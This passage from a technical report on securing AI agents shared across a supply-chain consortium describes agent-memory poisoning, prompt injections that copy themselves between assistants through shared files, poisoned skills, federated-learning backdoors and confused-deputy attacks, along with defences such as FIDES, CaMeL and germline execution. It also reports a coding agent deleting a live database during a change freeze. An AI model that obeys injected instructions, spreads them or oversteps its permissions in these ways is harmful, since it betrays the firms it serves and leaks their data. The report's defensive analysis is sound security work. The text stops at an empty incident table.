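A stored entry takes effect in four steps, which may be weeks apart:

1. Someone writes the entry, or an agent saves something it has read or heard.
2. The software indexes the entry, often by converting its text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Some systems also merge or summarise entries.
3. When a later request has a similar meaning, the software retrieves the entry and adds it to the model's context.
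4. The model uses the entry to choose a part, a tool or a next action.

An attacker needs text that the software will retrieve for the targeted request and that will then sway the model. PoisonedRAG, an early attack on document collections, used texts designed to meet both conditions. AgentPoison applied a similar idea to agents' memories and knowledge bases. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time with fewer than one poisoned entry per 1,000.

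AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store. In MINJA, the attacker only needs to query the agent, because the agent itself saves the malicious record while answering the attacker's questions.

Some published success rates cover only part of an attack. Lin and colleagues point out that a test which starts with a planted entry already in memory does not measure how often an agent would save it. If an agent saves 60% of planted entries and half of those later change its actions, the whole attack succeeds 30% of the time.

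An entry can also become more persuasive after someone writes it. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents sometimes stored a user's claim in more confident terms than the user had used. In the consortium, "this seal may fit" could become "this seal fits" without an attacker's involvement. Keeping the original wording next to each summary would let a reader notice the difference.

### Instructions that spread through shared files

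*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests whether an attack can spread between assistants that never communicate and have separate memories. The assistants are connected only by the ordinary files their users share.

The attacker hides instructions in one file. An assistant reads it and saves the attacker's goal in its memory, along with an instruction to pass the goal on. When its user later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant writes the goal into the draft and sends it to the attacker's web service. The service inserts a complete copy of the original instructions and returns the file. Another person gives this file to a second assistant, and the process repeats.

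The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social settings with 3 to 12 people, each of whom had an assistant running on OpenClaw. They placed one poisoned file in each simulation and ran each simulation twice with each of four models. They counted an assistant as infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal. An attack reached the second hop when an infected assistant wrote a file that infected another assistant.

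| Model | Assistants infected | Runs that reached the second hop | Runs that reached the fourth hop | Chance that an infected file infects a clean reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

The attack slowed mainly because assistants did not always copy it into the files they wrote. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, it reached 60–80% of assistants using Luna and 90–100% of those using GPT-OSS or DeepSeek.

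A few files and assistants caused most of the spread. In the larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file led to 22 of the 30 infections, 14 of them directly. A consortium's knowledge base will probably contain some entries that nearly every member's agents read, so reviewers should check those first and most often.

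The simulations favoured the attacker. All assistants in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the instructions to that model. The assistants could also contact any public website. If a firm blocks unknown sites, the attacker's web service cannot restore the instructions, which then degrade as assistants paraphrase them.

Tuning the attack for Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped a similar attempt on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of attacks reached a second hop. A stronger model makes the attack more expensive to develop, but this protects a federation less than it protects a single firm, because an attacker can reuse one successful text against every member that uses the same model.

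The study also cites an OpenAI report describing prompt injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. The injections emerged while OpenAI was training its models against simulated attacks, and the company observed no effect outside the simulation.

### Harmful lessons from successful work

Some agents write their own skills after reviewing tasks they have completed. No outsider uploads these skills to a registry, so the vetting procedure would not check them. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can produce a harmful skill using only genuine records of successful tasks.

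For example, the pump maker's agent may have saved money on fifteen orders by choosing a cheaper type of seal, always for cold-water pumps. If the resulting skill omits the cold-water condition, the agent may later order the same seal for a steam pump, where it fails, even though every record behind the skill was correct.

In SkillPoison, the attacker selects which successes the agent learns from and adds comments that credit one habit for each success. The attacker cannot change the tasks, the outputs or the test results. The researchers tested this attack on AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, two systems that turn experience into skills, using 15 successful records and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

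| Task | System | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | AutoSkill | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| | Trace2Skill | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | AutoSkill | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| | Trace2Skill | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
| Writing data-analysis code | AutoSkill | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
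| | Trace2Skill | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

The paper's abstract gives only the highest success rate, 95.7%. Guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right, so an accuracy of 3.8% means the skill made the model give the wrong answer almost every time. The attack also needed several records to work well. On the same task and system, it succeeded 23.5% of the time with five records and 73.5% with ten.

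When Zhang and colleagues left out the attacker's comments, AutoSkill's accuracy rose from 24% to 96% on the first task and from 57.6% to 90.5% on the second, but by only about one percentage point on the coding task. A consortium that builds skills from its members' records should therefore remove the contributors' explanations first, which takes little effort and may block much of the attack. Someone who did not contribute the records should choose which ones to use. A specialist should then check the conditions under which each new skill applies, because the attack removes this information.

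This attack requires control over which records the agent learns from, so an outsider would struggle to carry it out. A dishonest member could do it if the consortium let each firm choose which successful orders to submit.

### Rules for a shared knowledge base

Each entry should record the member and agent that wrote it, the source they used and every later change. The source matters because an honest distributor's agent may have copied a false claim from a web page. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory system that records the author, the connection through which the entry arrived and its history of changes. It also gives each author a trust score,

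trust = α / (α + β),

where α measures the evidence of good behaviour and β the evidence of bad behaviour. The system blocks an agent from writing when its score falls below 0.3.

Bhardwaj tested the scores in simulations with ten agents, each performing 200 operations. Honest agents ended with scores of about 0.95, and an agent that wrote false entries from the start ended with 0.05. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations, then wrote contradictory entries, and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25. If each bad entry counted equally, this agent would have written about three-quarters of its bad entries before the system blocked it.

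Bhardwaj was testing his own system, and he measured scores rather than whether fewer attacks succeeded. The scores also depend on the software recognising a bad entry, which is the hard part in a parts database. The recorded authorship is more useful than the score, because the secretariat can use it to find everything a compromised member wrote. Recording it also takes little storage. In Bhardwaj's tests, 10,000 entries took up only 13.6 megabytes. Writing slowed when many agents wrote at once, with a median delay of 387 milliseconds for ten agents, but a parts consortium would hardly notice this.

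Most agents need to read the knowledge base, but few need to write to it. Suppose each of the 25 firms runs three agents, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance per year of taking over each one. If all 75 can write, the attacker has a 53% chance of controlling at least one writer. If each firm allows only one agent to write, the chance falls to 22%. This adds work inside each firm, because a shipping agent that notices a late delivery has to report it to the agent with write access. That agent must not save whatever it is told, or an attacker could reach the knowledge base through it, much as in MINJA. It should write only after a defined event, such as a completed delivery.

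New entries can wait in quarantine, a separate area that members' agents do not search, while software and people check them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an off-the-shelf classifier detected every infected memory by looking for instructions that did not seem to come from the user. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories (17%), but these resembled instructions, so the rate for ordinary entries is probably lower. If members add 500 entries a month, a 17% rate would mean about 83 false alarms, or seven hours of work at five minutes each. The classifier may miss other attacks, because all the infected memories came from one attack with distinctive wording.

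Quarantine also delays useful information. A warning that a port is closed today has little value after three days. A classifier that looks for instructions will miss a false statement, such as one that names the wrong replacement for a seal.

For such statements, the consortium can require confirmation from other members. How well this works depends on who chooses those members. Suppose three of the 25 firms are colluding, and one submits a false entry that needs two confirmations. If that firm chooses who confirms the entry, it will choose its two accomplices. If the secretariat picks two of the other 24 firms at random, the chance of getting both accomplices is 2/24 × 1/23, or about 0.4%. For a rare seal that only six firms trade in, including all three colluding firms, only five others can confirm the entry, and the chance rises to 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%. Ko and colleagues also warn that colluding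 agents can outvote honest ones.

Two confirmations are worth little more than one if both firms consulted the same manual. The secretariat should ask each firm which seal replaces the old one, without showing it the proposed answer, and record where the firm found its answer. This takes people's time, and some correct entries will wait a long time because nobody else knows the part. The percentages are calculated, not measured, so the consortium should test the procedure with a few deliberately false entries.

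Finally, the secretariat should keep old versions of the knowledge base. At the size Bhardwaj measured, a full copy every day for a year would need about five gigabytes. Restoring an old copy has a bigger drawback, because it removes honest entries along with poisoned ones. With 500 new entries a month, going back six weeks would remove about 750 entries.

Deleting only the false entry avoids that loss but can leave the entry's effects behind. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents wrote new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Each entry should therefore list the entries it came from. Such recovery tools are still uncommon. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey based on 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call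 rollback the rarest capability.

Applying every control to every entry would make the knowledge base too slow, so the consortium could vary the controls according to the damage a false entry might do. The periods in the table are suggestions.

| Entry | Who may write it | What happens before agents can use it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery problem | One agent per member | An automatic scan for instructions | After 14 days |
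| Equivalent part | One agent per member | Scan, quarantine and two confirmations from firms that the secretariat picks | After a year |
| Pricing convention | The secretariat | Approval by three members | When the members replace it |
| Procedure or skill | Nobody, through the knowledge base | The full admission procedure for components | When the component changes |

A false report of a delivery problem could still make 25 firms avoid an honest haulier for two weeks. The members accept that risk in return for fast warnings, and can reduce it by having a person confirm any decision to drop a haulier.

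### Updates to a shared model

Members may also want to train a common model, for example to predict late deliveries, without sharing their order records. They could use federated learning, in which a coordinator merges the members' parameter changes. Once the coordinator merges a poisoned change, there is no separate false entry to find and delete.

Ko and colleagues describe how poisoning could spread between two organisations that moderate online content. An attacker relabels disguised advertisements as acceptable in the first organisation's training data, so its model learns to let them through. The second organisation then adds the first one's update to its own model, which becomes less likely to detect the advertisements. After several rounds, both models miss them. Neither organisation notices, because each checks only how well the model fits its own data. Ko and colleagues have not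 tested this scenario.

Robust averaging limits how far one firm can move the merged model. Suppose five firms propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 to the same parameter. The mean is 2.6, but it would be 1.0 without the last firm. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, which gives 1.03.

The attacker still raised the result 0.03 above the four honest firms' average of 1.0, because trimming also removed the lowest honest value. The attacker could have had the same effect without standing out by sending 1.1 instead of 9.0.

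Coordination between attackers makes this worse. Suppose three honest firms send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers each send 1.1. The trimmed mean is 1.07. If this happens in every round, the errors add up to 1.0 after 15 rounds, as much as one round of honest training. Stricter trimming does not help in this case, because dropping the two highest and two lowest values leaves only the middle one, 1.1.

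The example covers one parameter, but a model may have millions. Attackers can create a backdoor by making small changes to many parameters that together produce a wrong answer for certain inputs. DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* summarises research by IBM, Princeton and others on training between military allies. The researchers inserted a backdoor while keeping the attack inconspicuous. Their proposed defence limits the attacker's total influence by capping the size of each member's update and keeping only its largest changes. A cap would stop a value like 9.0 but not one like 1.1. The summary calls the defence provable but gives no success rates, and the published studies it cites date from 2019.

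Robust averaging also discards information from honest members. A member that ships to remote mines may have unusual delays, and trimming could remove exactly what its data would add to the model. The coordinator must also see individual firms' updates to compare them, which conflicts with methods that hide those updates to protect trade secrets.

Members should therefore test the merged model before installing it. The secretariat could keep a private set of past deliveries that covers every haulier and run each new version on it. If predictions for one haulier suddenly improve without a matching change in its deliveries, someone should investigate. Ko and colleagues propose a similar fixed test after every update and suggest planting artificial errors to measure how long detection takes. Such tests can miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare input.

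The secretariat should also keep every earlier version of the model and each firm's separate updates. If it learns that one member's updates were poisoned, it can restore the version from before the first poisoned update. Subtracting that member's updates from the current model would not be enough, because the other 24 firms calculated their later updates from the poisoned model and would have to repeat that training.

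## Limiting what a poisoned component can do

Every check described so far lets some attacks through. For *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 signed tool releases that did their advertised job but also contained hidden malicious code. After they disguised the code, a static scan flagged one release and a trial run of three calls flagged 28. The pump maker should therefore assume that it has already installed something malicious. It can still limit how much money an attacker could take, which data could leak and how many partners would be affected.

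### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Agents are prone to this because text from outsiders influences what they do. Suppose the consortium's unit converter has no network access, no credentials and no permission to spend. It converts 25.4 millimetres to one inch, but adds an instruction for the agent to email the firm's price list to a certain address. If the model follows it, the ordering agent sends the email from its own account. A permission check would find nothing wrong, because the converter only returned text and the firm allows the agent to send email.

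Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the broad permissions and long-lived credentials that firms give agents so that they can finish any task. The agent uses this authority for an action the original request does not justify. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues add in *Securing Agentic AI* that checking each tool's privileges cannot prevent this, because the firm has authorised every individual action. The pump maker can give the agent less authority for each task, or check the source of the text that led to an action.

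### Permissions that are dangerous together

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads text that outsiders can write, has access to sensitive data and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. The agents in ContextCrush and ForcedLeak had all three.

The pump maker could create the same combination by accident. Its agent might use one tool to search the knowledge base, another to read confidential prices and a third to message suppliers. Reviewers could reasonably approve each tool separately, but they could not review every combination, because 40 components form 9,880 groups of three. Instead, they can record which of the three abilities each component has. The host software then refuses to open any tool that, together with those already open in the task, would provide all three.

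The combination appears to be common, based on figures from the security vendor Noma. Help Net Security reports that Noma assessed hundreds of popular tool servers and skills, and that half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data. A firm could therefore acquire the whole combination by installing one server. Noma also reports well over a hundred high-risk tools in a typical company. However, Noma has a commercial interest in high counts, and a risky ability is not necessarily a flaw, since an email tool has to send email.

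Other combinations of permissions allow other kinds of harm. Access to untrusted text and the ability to run code were enough for an attack called DockerDash, in which an attacker hid instructions in a software package's description and an AI assistant that inspected the package ran them. A single permission can be enough even without an attacker. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a period when nobody was supposed to make changes.

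### Containment in five layers

Suppose the seal-buying skill is malicious and has passed every check. The pump maker can contain it in five steps, each limiting what the skill can still do after the previous one.

The first step is to run each component in a separate process, under an account that can read only what the component needs. The skill's script needs only a table of part numbers, so it should have no access tokens to steal. A poisoned script can still return false part numbers, or instructions for the model.

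The host should also limit the agent's own permissions to the current task. If the ordering agent has a standing credential for 24 partners, each with a monthly limit of €20,000, someone who misuses it could spend €480,000 in a month. A credential for one seal order might be limited to one supplier, €4,000 and one hour. The host should set these limits from the buyer's request before the model reads any outside text. Otherwise, an injected instruction could cause the model to request a larger credential.

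The host should also let each process contact only the addresses approved for it. The script needs none, so it cannot upload anything. But the ordering agent has to reach suppliers, and a dishonest supplier could receive stolen data at an approved address.

The agent should use a separate context for each partner to limit what such a supplier could learn. If it requests quotes from two seal suppliers in separate contexts, neither can extract the other's price, because that price is not in the context. Ordinary software can compare the two prices afterwards. However, the agent can no longer use one supplier's offer to bargain with the other.

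Finally, a person should approve actions that the firm cannot undo. For a payment, the approval screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the proposed call, because a misled model could describe them inaccurately.

Even with these limits, the skill could make the firm buy €3,600 worth of the wrong seals or put a misleading sentence into a summary that another agent trusts. For such cases, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends tracking information flow as well as limiting permissions.

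### A payment refused

Taint tracking labels data with its origin and carries the label through every later step. Information-flow control uses these labels to decide whether an action may proceed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose labels record whether data is trusted and who may read it.

When an agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is. Only parties that may read both items may read the result:

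readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Two rules then apply to tool calls. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may proceed only if everything that led to it is trusted. A call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

In the example below, a buyer at the pump maker asks the agent to settle the seal supplier's account.

| Step | Trusted? | Who may read the result | Decision |
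|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer makes the request | Yes | Anyone | |
| The agent reads the supplier's file, which states an amount and a bank account | No | Pump maker and supplier | |
| The agent reads the firm's confidential discount record | No | Pump maker | |
| The agent summarises both | No | Pump maker | |
| The agent tries to pay the account named in the summary | No | | Refused, because a payment must be trusted |
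| The agent tries to send the summary to the supplier | No | Pump maker | Refused, because the supplier may not read it |

The discount record is trusted, but the context remains untrusted because it contains the supplier's file. The software doesn't need to detect a prompt injection, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker. However, the software also blocks the payment when the file is harmless, which makes the method frustrating to use.

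FIDES can avoid many of these refusals by hiding untrusted data from the main model. It stores the file in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the file and answer in a restricted format. The pump maker could ask it, yes or no, whether the amount in the file matches a particular order. If the answer is yes, the host would pay the amount recorded in the order to the account in the firm's own records.

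An instruction in the file could still make the second model wrongly answer "yes". The firm might then pay an incorrect bill, but only up to the price of something it had ordered, and only to the right supplier. FIDES can let such an answer influence a payment because a yes or no carries only one bit of information.

An outsider can still learn secrets from an agent's decisions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES deliberately does not track these leaks. If the agent accepts every quote below a secret maximum price, a supplier learns from each reply whether the maximum is above its quote. By halving the remaining range each time, it could find the maximum among 1,000 possible prices with ten quotes, since 2^10 = 1,024. Costa and colleagues explain that a stricter rule would block almost all outside communication after an agent had read a secret. Limiting the number of quotes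 per order is more practical.

### CaMeL and FIDES in tests

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES, in which the main model chooses one step at a time. CaMeL's privileged model writes a short program for the whole task from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the system opens the supplier's file. A quarantined model processes outside text but can't call tools. The software that runs the program tracks the source of every value and can check a policy before each tool call.

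Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

| | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
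| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without FIDES. FIDES mainly recovers some of the usefulness lost to the checks, about 8 percentage points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1. Travel is an exception. The ordinary agent lost no usefulness there because the policy allowed many travel tools to work with untrusted data, while GPT-4o had difficulty using FIDES's variables.

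The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers already knew which fields the benchmark's attacks used, and marked those as untrusted. The pump maker would have to work out which fields in its own data an attacker could use, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusted would pass the checks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL with newer models. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original CaMeL paper. The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies on data, so the test measures only the protection from fixed plans.

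Most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. A firm that uses these newer models may still need CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against relying on the benchmark result, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

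In a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Stronger models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tests CaMeL on newly written attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, only 2.5% did, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence in the test, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single successful attack. The difference in task completion is large enough to take seriously even in a small test.

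Neither system guarantees accurate data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a fixed plan determines which calls can run, but outside text can still influence the values in those calls and which branch the agent follows. A supplier's file could make the quarantined model report 4,000 seals instead of 400, and the spending limit would have to catch the error.

### Data that a tool carries from one call to the next

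Labels on a tool's replies are reliable only if each reply depends solely on the current call. Aun and colleagues show that a malicious tool can violate this condition. A locally installed tool server usually starts once and keeps running, so the same process handles every document the agent gives it.

Suppose the pump maker uses a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents with the help of an outside recognition service. The tool processes a salary sheet locally, and hidden code in the tool keeps a copy. Later the agent asks the tool to read an invoice, which it is allowed to send to the service. The hidden code adds the salary sheet to that request. The tool's signature is valid, the service's address is on the approved list, and the reply has the invoice's label.

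The tool can also mix data within one call. If the agent supplies an invoice and a salary sheet together, the hidden code can send both to a service that is allowed to see only the invoice. Starting a new process for every call would not prevent this.

Aun and colleagues tested the carry-over attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's open-source system for restricting which files and addresses a tool may use. In its stronger configurations, MCPGuard blocked direct transfers to unlisted addresses every time. But the carried-over data left through the approved service in all three trials, under all seven configurations. By design, MCPGuard controls where a tool sends data, not which documents the data comes from.

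CaMeL missed a similar attack. A tool repeated a private email in its second reply, CaMeL's software labelled the reply as public, and its policy allowed the text to go to an untrusted recipient. The attack works only if the firm has declared that the tool has no side effects, which is an easy mistake to make with a signed tool that appears to work properly. The researchers had no FIDES code to test, but they tested labels of the same kind.

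Their remedy is germline execution, which controls what data the tool's code can see instead of trying to detect malicious code:

1. The host starts the tool in a clean process that never receives any user data.
2. For each call, the host groups the possible recipients by which of the call's documents they may see.
3. It makes one copy of the clean process for each group and gives it only those documents.
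4. A separate program, the broker, forwards a request to a recipient only if it comes from that recipient's copy.
5. The host deletes the copies when the call ends.

If a call includes the invoice and the salary sheet, the first copy of the tool receives only the invoice and may contact the recognition service. The second receives both documents but can return its answer only to the agent. Hidden code can run in both copies, but the copy that can contact the service doesn't have the salary sheet. If a tool needs to remember something between calls, the broker stores it separately for each level of access. Aun and colleagues prove that this prevents data from reaching any recipient that isn't allowed to see it, provided the copies are properly isolated and the broker and labels are correct.

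They ran 51 attack cases three times against each of six set-ups, for 153 runs per set-up.

| Protection | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| Signature and a fixed publisher key | 74.5% |
| The same, with a label on each reply | 70.6% |
| The same, with limits on files and addresses | 33.3% |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 9.8% |
| A clean copy for each call, holding all its data | 5.9% |
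| Germline execution | 0% |

The researchers also had a language model generate 91 working malicious variants. A list of approved addresses stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's server and none of the 20 that used an approved address. Germline execution stopped all 91. The researchers designed the attacks as well as the defence, and their detector looked for planted markers in a fixed set of encodings. Other teams need to try to break the system before anyone relies on this result.

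The delay is small. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds. When a language model chose the tool calls, it completed all seven test tasks. The median run took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other protections tested. Each waiting clean process uses about 12 megabytes of memory, so 40 local tools would need about half a gigabyte.

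Germline execution has limitations that matter more than the delay. The pump maker can't copy a remote tool, such as the one for comparing prices, so the host must assume that each reply may contain anything the tool was ever allowed to see. This can block legitimate uses. A tool that keeps information in its own memory loses that information after every call unless its developer changes the tool to use the broker's storage. Germline execution also protects only against disclosure, so a malicious tool could still send a harmful command to an approved address.

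### Labels at a company boundary

A label exists only in the software that tracks it, so if the pump maker's agent sends the supplier's agent an ordinary text message, the text arrives without its labels.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the problem among agents of a single system, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent put the summary, which carried the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark relied on it.

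They fixed it by splitting each message into a trusted instruction and data that the receiving agent's planning model can't access. The software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Successful attacks fell from 0.2% to zero, and task success fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. This worked because one operator controlled all the agents and ran the same software for each. Reid and colleagues emphasise that no member of a federation has such control over the others.

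The pump maker can protect itself from untrusted data without the supplier's help, by marking everything from the supplier as untrusted, whatever the supplier claims. But it has to rely on the supplier to enforce the confidentiality part of a label, because once a drawing has reached the supplier, only the supplier's software can stop it from going further.

A message with both parts might look like this:

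```json
{
  "instruction": "Quote a price for the attached part.",
  "data": {
    "drawing": {
      "file": "shaft-seal-0417.pdf",
      "written_by": ["pump-maker.example"],
      "may_be_read_by": ["pump-maker.example", "seal-supplier.example"]
    }
  }
}
```

If the supplier's agent tried to forward the drawing to the haulier, the supplier's software should refuse, because the haulier is not on the list. For this to work, both companies have to agree on five points:

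- They use the same identifiers for companies.
- Instructions and data go in separate fields, and the receiver never treats data as instructions.
- Anything derived from labelled data keeps the label's restrictions.
- Data without a label counts as untrusted, and only the two companies may read it.
- Only the company that owns the data may allow more readers, and both companies record the change.

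The sender should sign the labels together with the data so that nobody can alter them on the way. The contract must require the supplier to obey the labels, because a signature does not ensure this. The pump maker should also keep its most valuable data out of messages.

### Lost usefulness and approval fatigue

Once an agent has read one confidential document, the software may label everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential, a problem known as label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

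*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates, without language models, how the arrangement of agents affects the share of tool calls that carry a sensitive label. No arrangement eliminated the problem, but labels spread less when agents could communicate directly than when data passed through intermediaries, and less when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. The pump maker could therefore give only one pricing agent access to confidential prices. Adding more agents also helped, but it creates more connections to monitor: five fully connected agents have 10, while 20 have 190.

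Another approach is to remove labels from text that an input did not influence. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels in a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, but had a miss rate of 3.9%. That rate may be acceptable for delivery dates, but seems too high for payments.

Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much a successful attack would cost. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent without checks. Suppose, for illustration, that each uncompleted task costs the firm €5 of an employee's time. The checks then cost an average of about €1.70 per task. If a successful attack would cost €20,000, the checks pay for themselves by preventing one attack in about every 12,000 tasks. If it would cost only €100, they must prevent one in about every 58. The pump maker should therefore apply strict checks to payments and confidential prices,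 and lighter ones to searches for spare parts.

A firm can recover some of the lost tasks by asking a person to approve actions the software would otherwise refuse. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, but do not measure this effect. Repeated attempts can get past even an attentive person. If an employee catches 90% of malicious requests and an attacker can make five, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

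Labels can reduce the number of approval requests by showing which actions outside data has influenced. Suppose the pump maker's agents propose 120 orders and payments a day. An employee who spent one minute on each would need two hours to approve them all. If 100 of them depend only on trusted data and stay within the limits of their grants, the host can allow those automatically, leaving 20 minutes of work. If a bank account appears only in a supplier's file, the host should refuse to pay it and should not offer an approval button. The employee would have to call the supplier on a known number and enter the new account in the firm's records before the agent could use it as trusted data.

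## Detecting, revoking and recovering across organisations

Containment limits the damage a poisoned component can do in each task, but the component keeps running until somebody notices it. Detection can take a long time in a federation because each firm may see only a small anomaly.

### Small anomalies in separate logs

Ko and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case from finance. An attacker takes over one company's financial agent and uses it to slightly alter a quarterly revenue forecast. Another company's trading agent relies on the forecast and makes a large, bad trade. The trading company's auditors can see the forecast but not how it was changed. The supplying company's auditors don't know about the trade, so they have little reason to investigate. Nobody has a record of the full sequence of events, and the attacker escapes blame.

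Companies keep logs in different systems and for different periods, and A2A hides the tools and data that a partner's agent used. The language model also makes tracing harder because it processes everything in its context together, without labelling each source. An investigator can ask the model to name its source, or estimate how much each input influenced the answer. Ko and colleagues consider such methods only partly informative for one model and even less so for a chain of models. Taint tracking keeps source labels outside the model, but only at companies that use it.

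Suppose an attacker makes the consortium's price-comparison tool overstate seal prices by 2%. Individual quotes normally differ from a fair price by about 5% in either direction. If the pump maker orders seals four times a day, its daily average varies by about 2.5% by chance (5% / √4), so the extra 2% looks unremarkable. The 25 firms together place 100 orders a day, so their average varies by only 0.5% (5% / √100), which makes the overstatement stand out.

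Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of pooled monitoring for federations. Members would need to reveal only the percentage by which each quote differed from an independent reference price, not their own prices. Without such a reference, the secretariat could mistake a genuine rise in seal prices for an attack.

### A joint audit log

Pooled figures can reveal that something is wrong, but investigators still have to follow individual events from firm to firm to find the cause. Reid and colleagues propose a joint audit log for this purpose, with three parts:

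- **Shared identities:** every agent has a verifiable link to the organisation responsible for it.
- **Signed segments:** each member records what its own agents did and signs that part of the log.
- **Tamper-evident storage:** members can detect any later change to the record.

If every firm involved in a seal order logs the same order number, an investigator can trace a wrong delivery date from the pump maker through the supplier's records to the haulier's.

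A signed record commits its author to a version of events but does not prove that the events happened. If the supplier's agent quoted €11 and the supplier logs €9, the signature on the log is still valid. For messages between firms, investigators can compare both sides' records, although a mismatch does not show which record is wrong. For events inside a firm, such as the part number a script returned, there is usually no second record to compare.

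The consortium can make false records harder to produce by requiring each member to submit a hash of its latest log segment every ten minutes. The full log can stay at the firm. A firm that wanted to hide its part in an incident would then have to falsify its log almost immediately, probably before it knew there would be an investigation. Each segment should include a secret random value, because otherwise a competitor could discover a short entry, such as a price, by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match.

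Members should also record file access and network traffic with software the agent can't control, because an audit log can miss an attack. In their study of agent skills, Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill sent a developer's entire code project to an outside server. The attack took four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

Reid and colleagues warn that agent vendors may implement identity standards differently, and that no institution has clear responsibility for connecting them. The consortium can reduce this problem by agreeing on a few common fields, such as the order number, agent, component hash and time.

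### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an attacker has tampered with version 1.5 of the seal-buying skill, and the reviewers have missed the change. The skill's script now replaces some part numbers with that of an unsuitable seal, and the skill includes an instruction for agents to save a note recommending this seal. All 25 firms install it at hour 0. Twenty-two run the script in isolation, but three let it reach the internet and read their agents' access tokens, which it steals.

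| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
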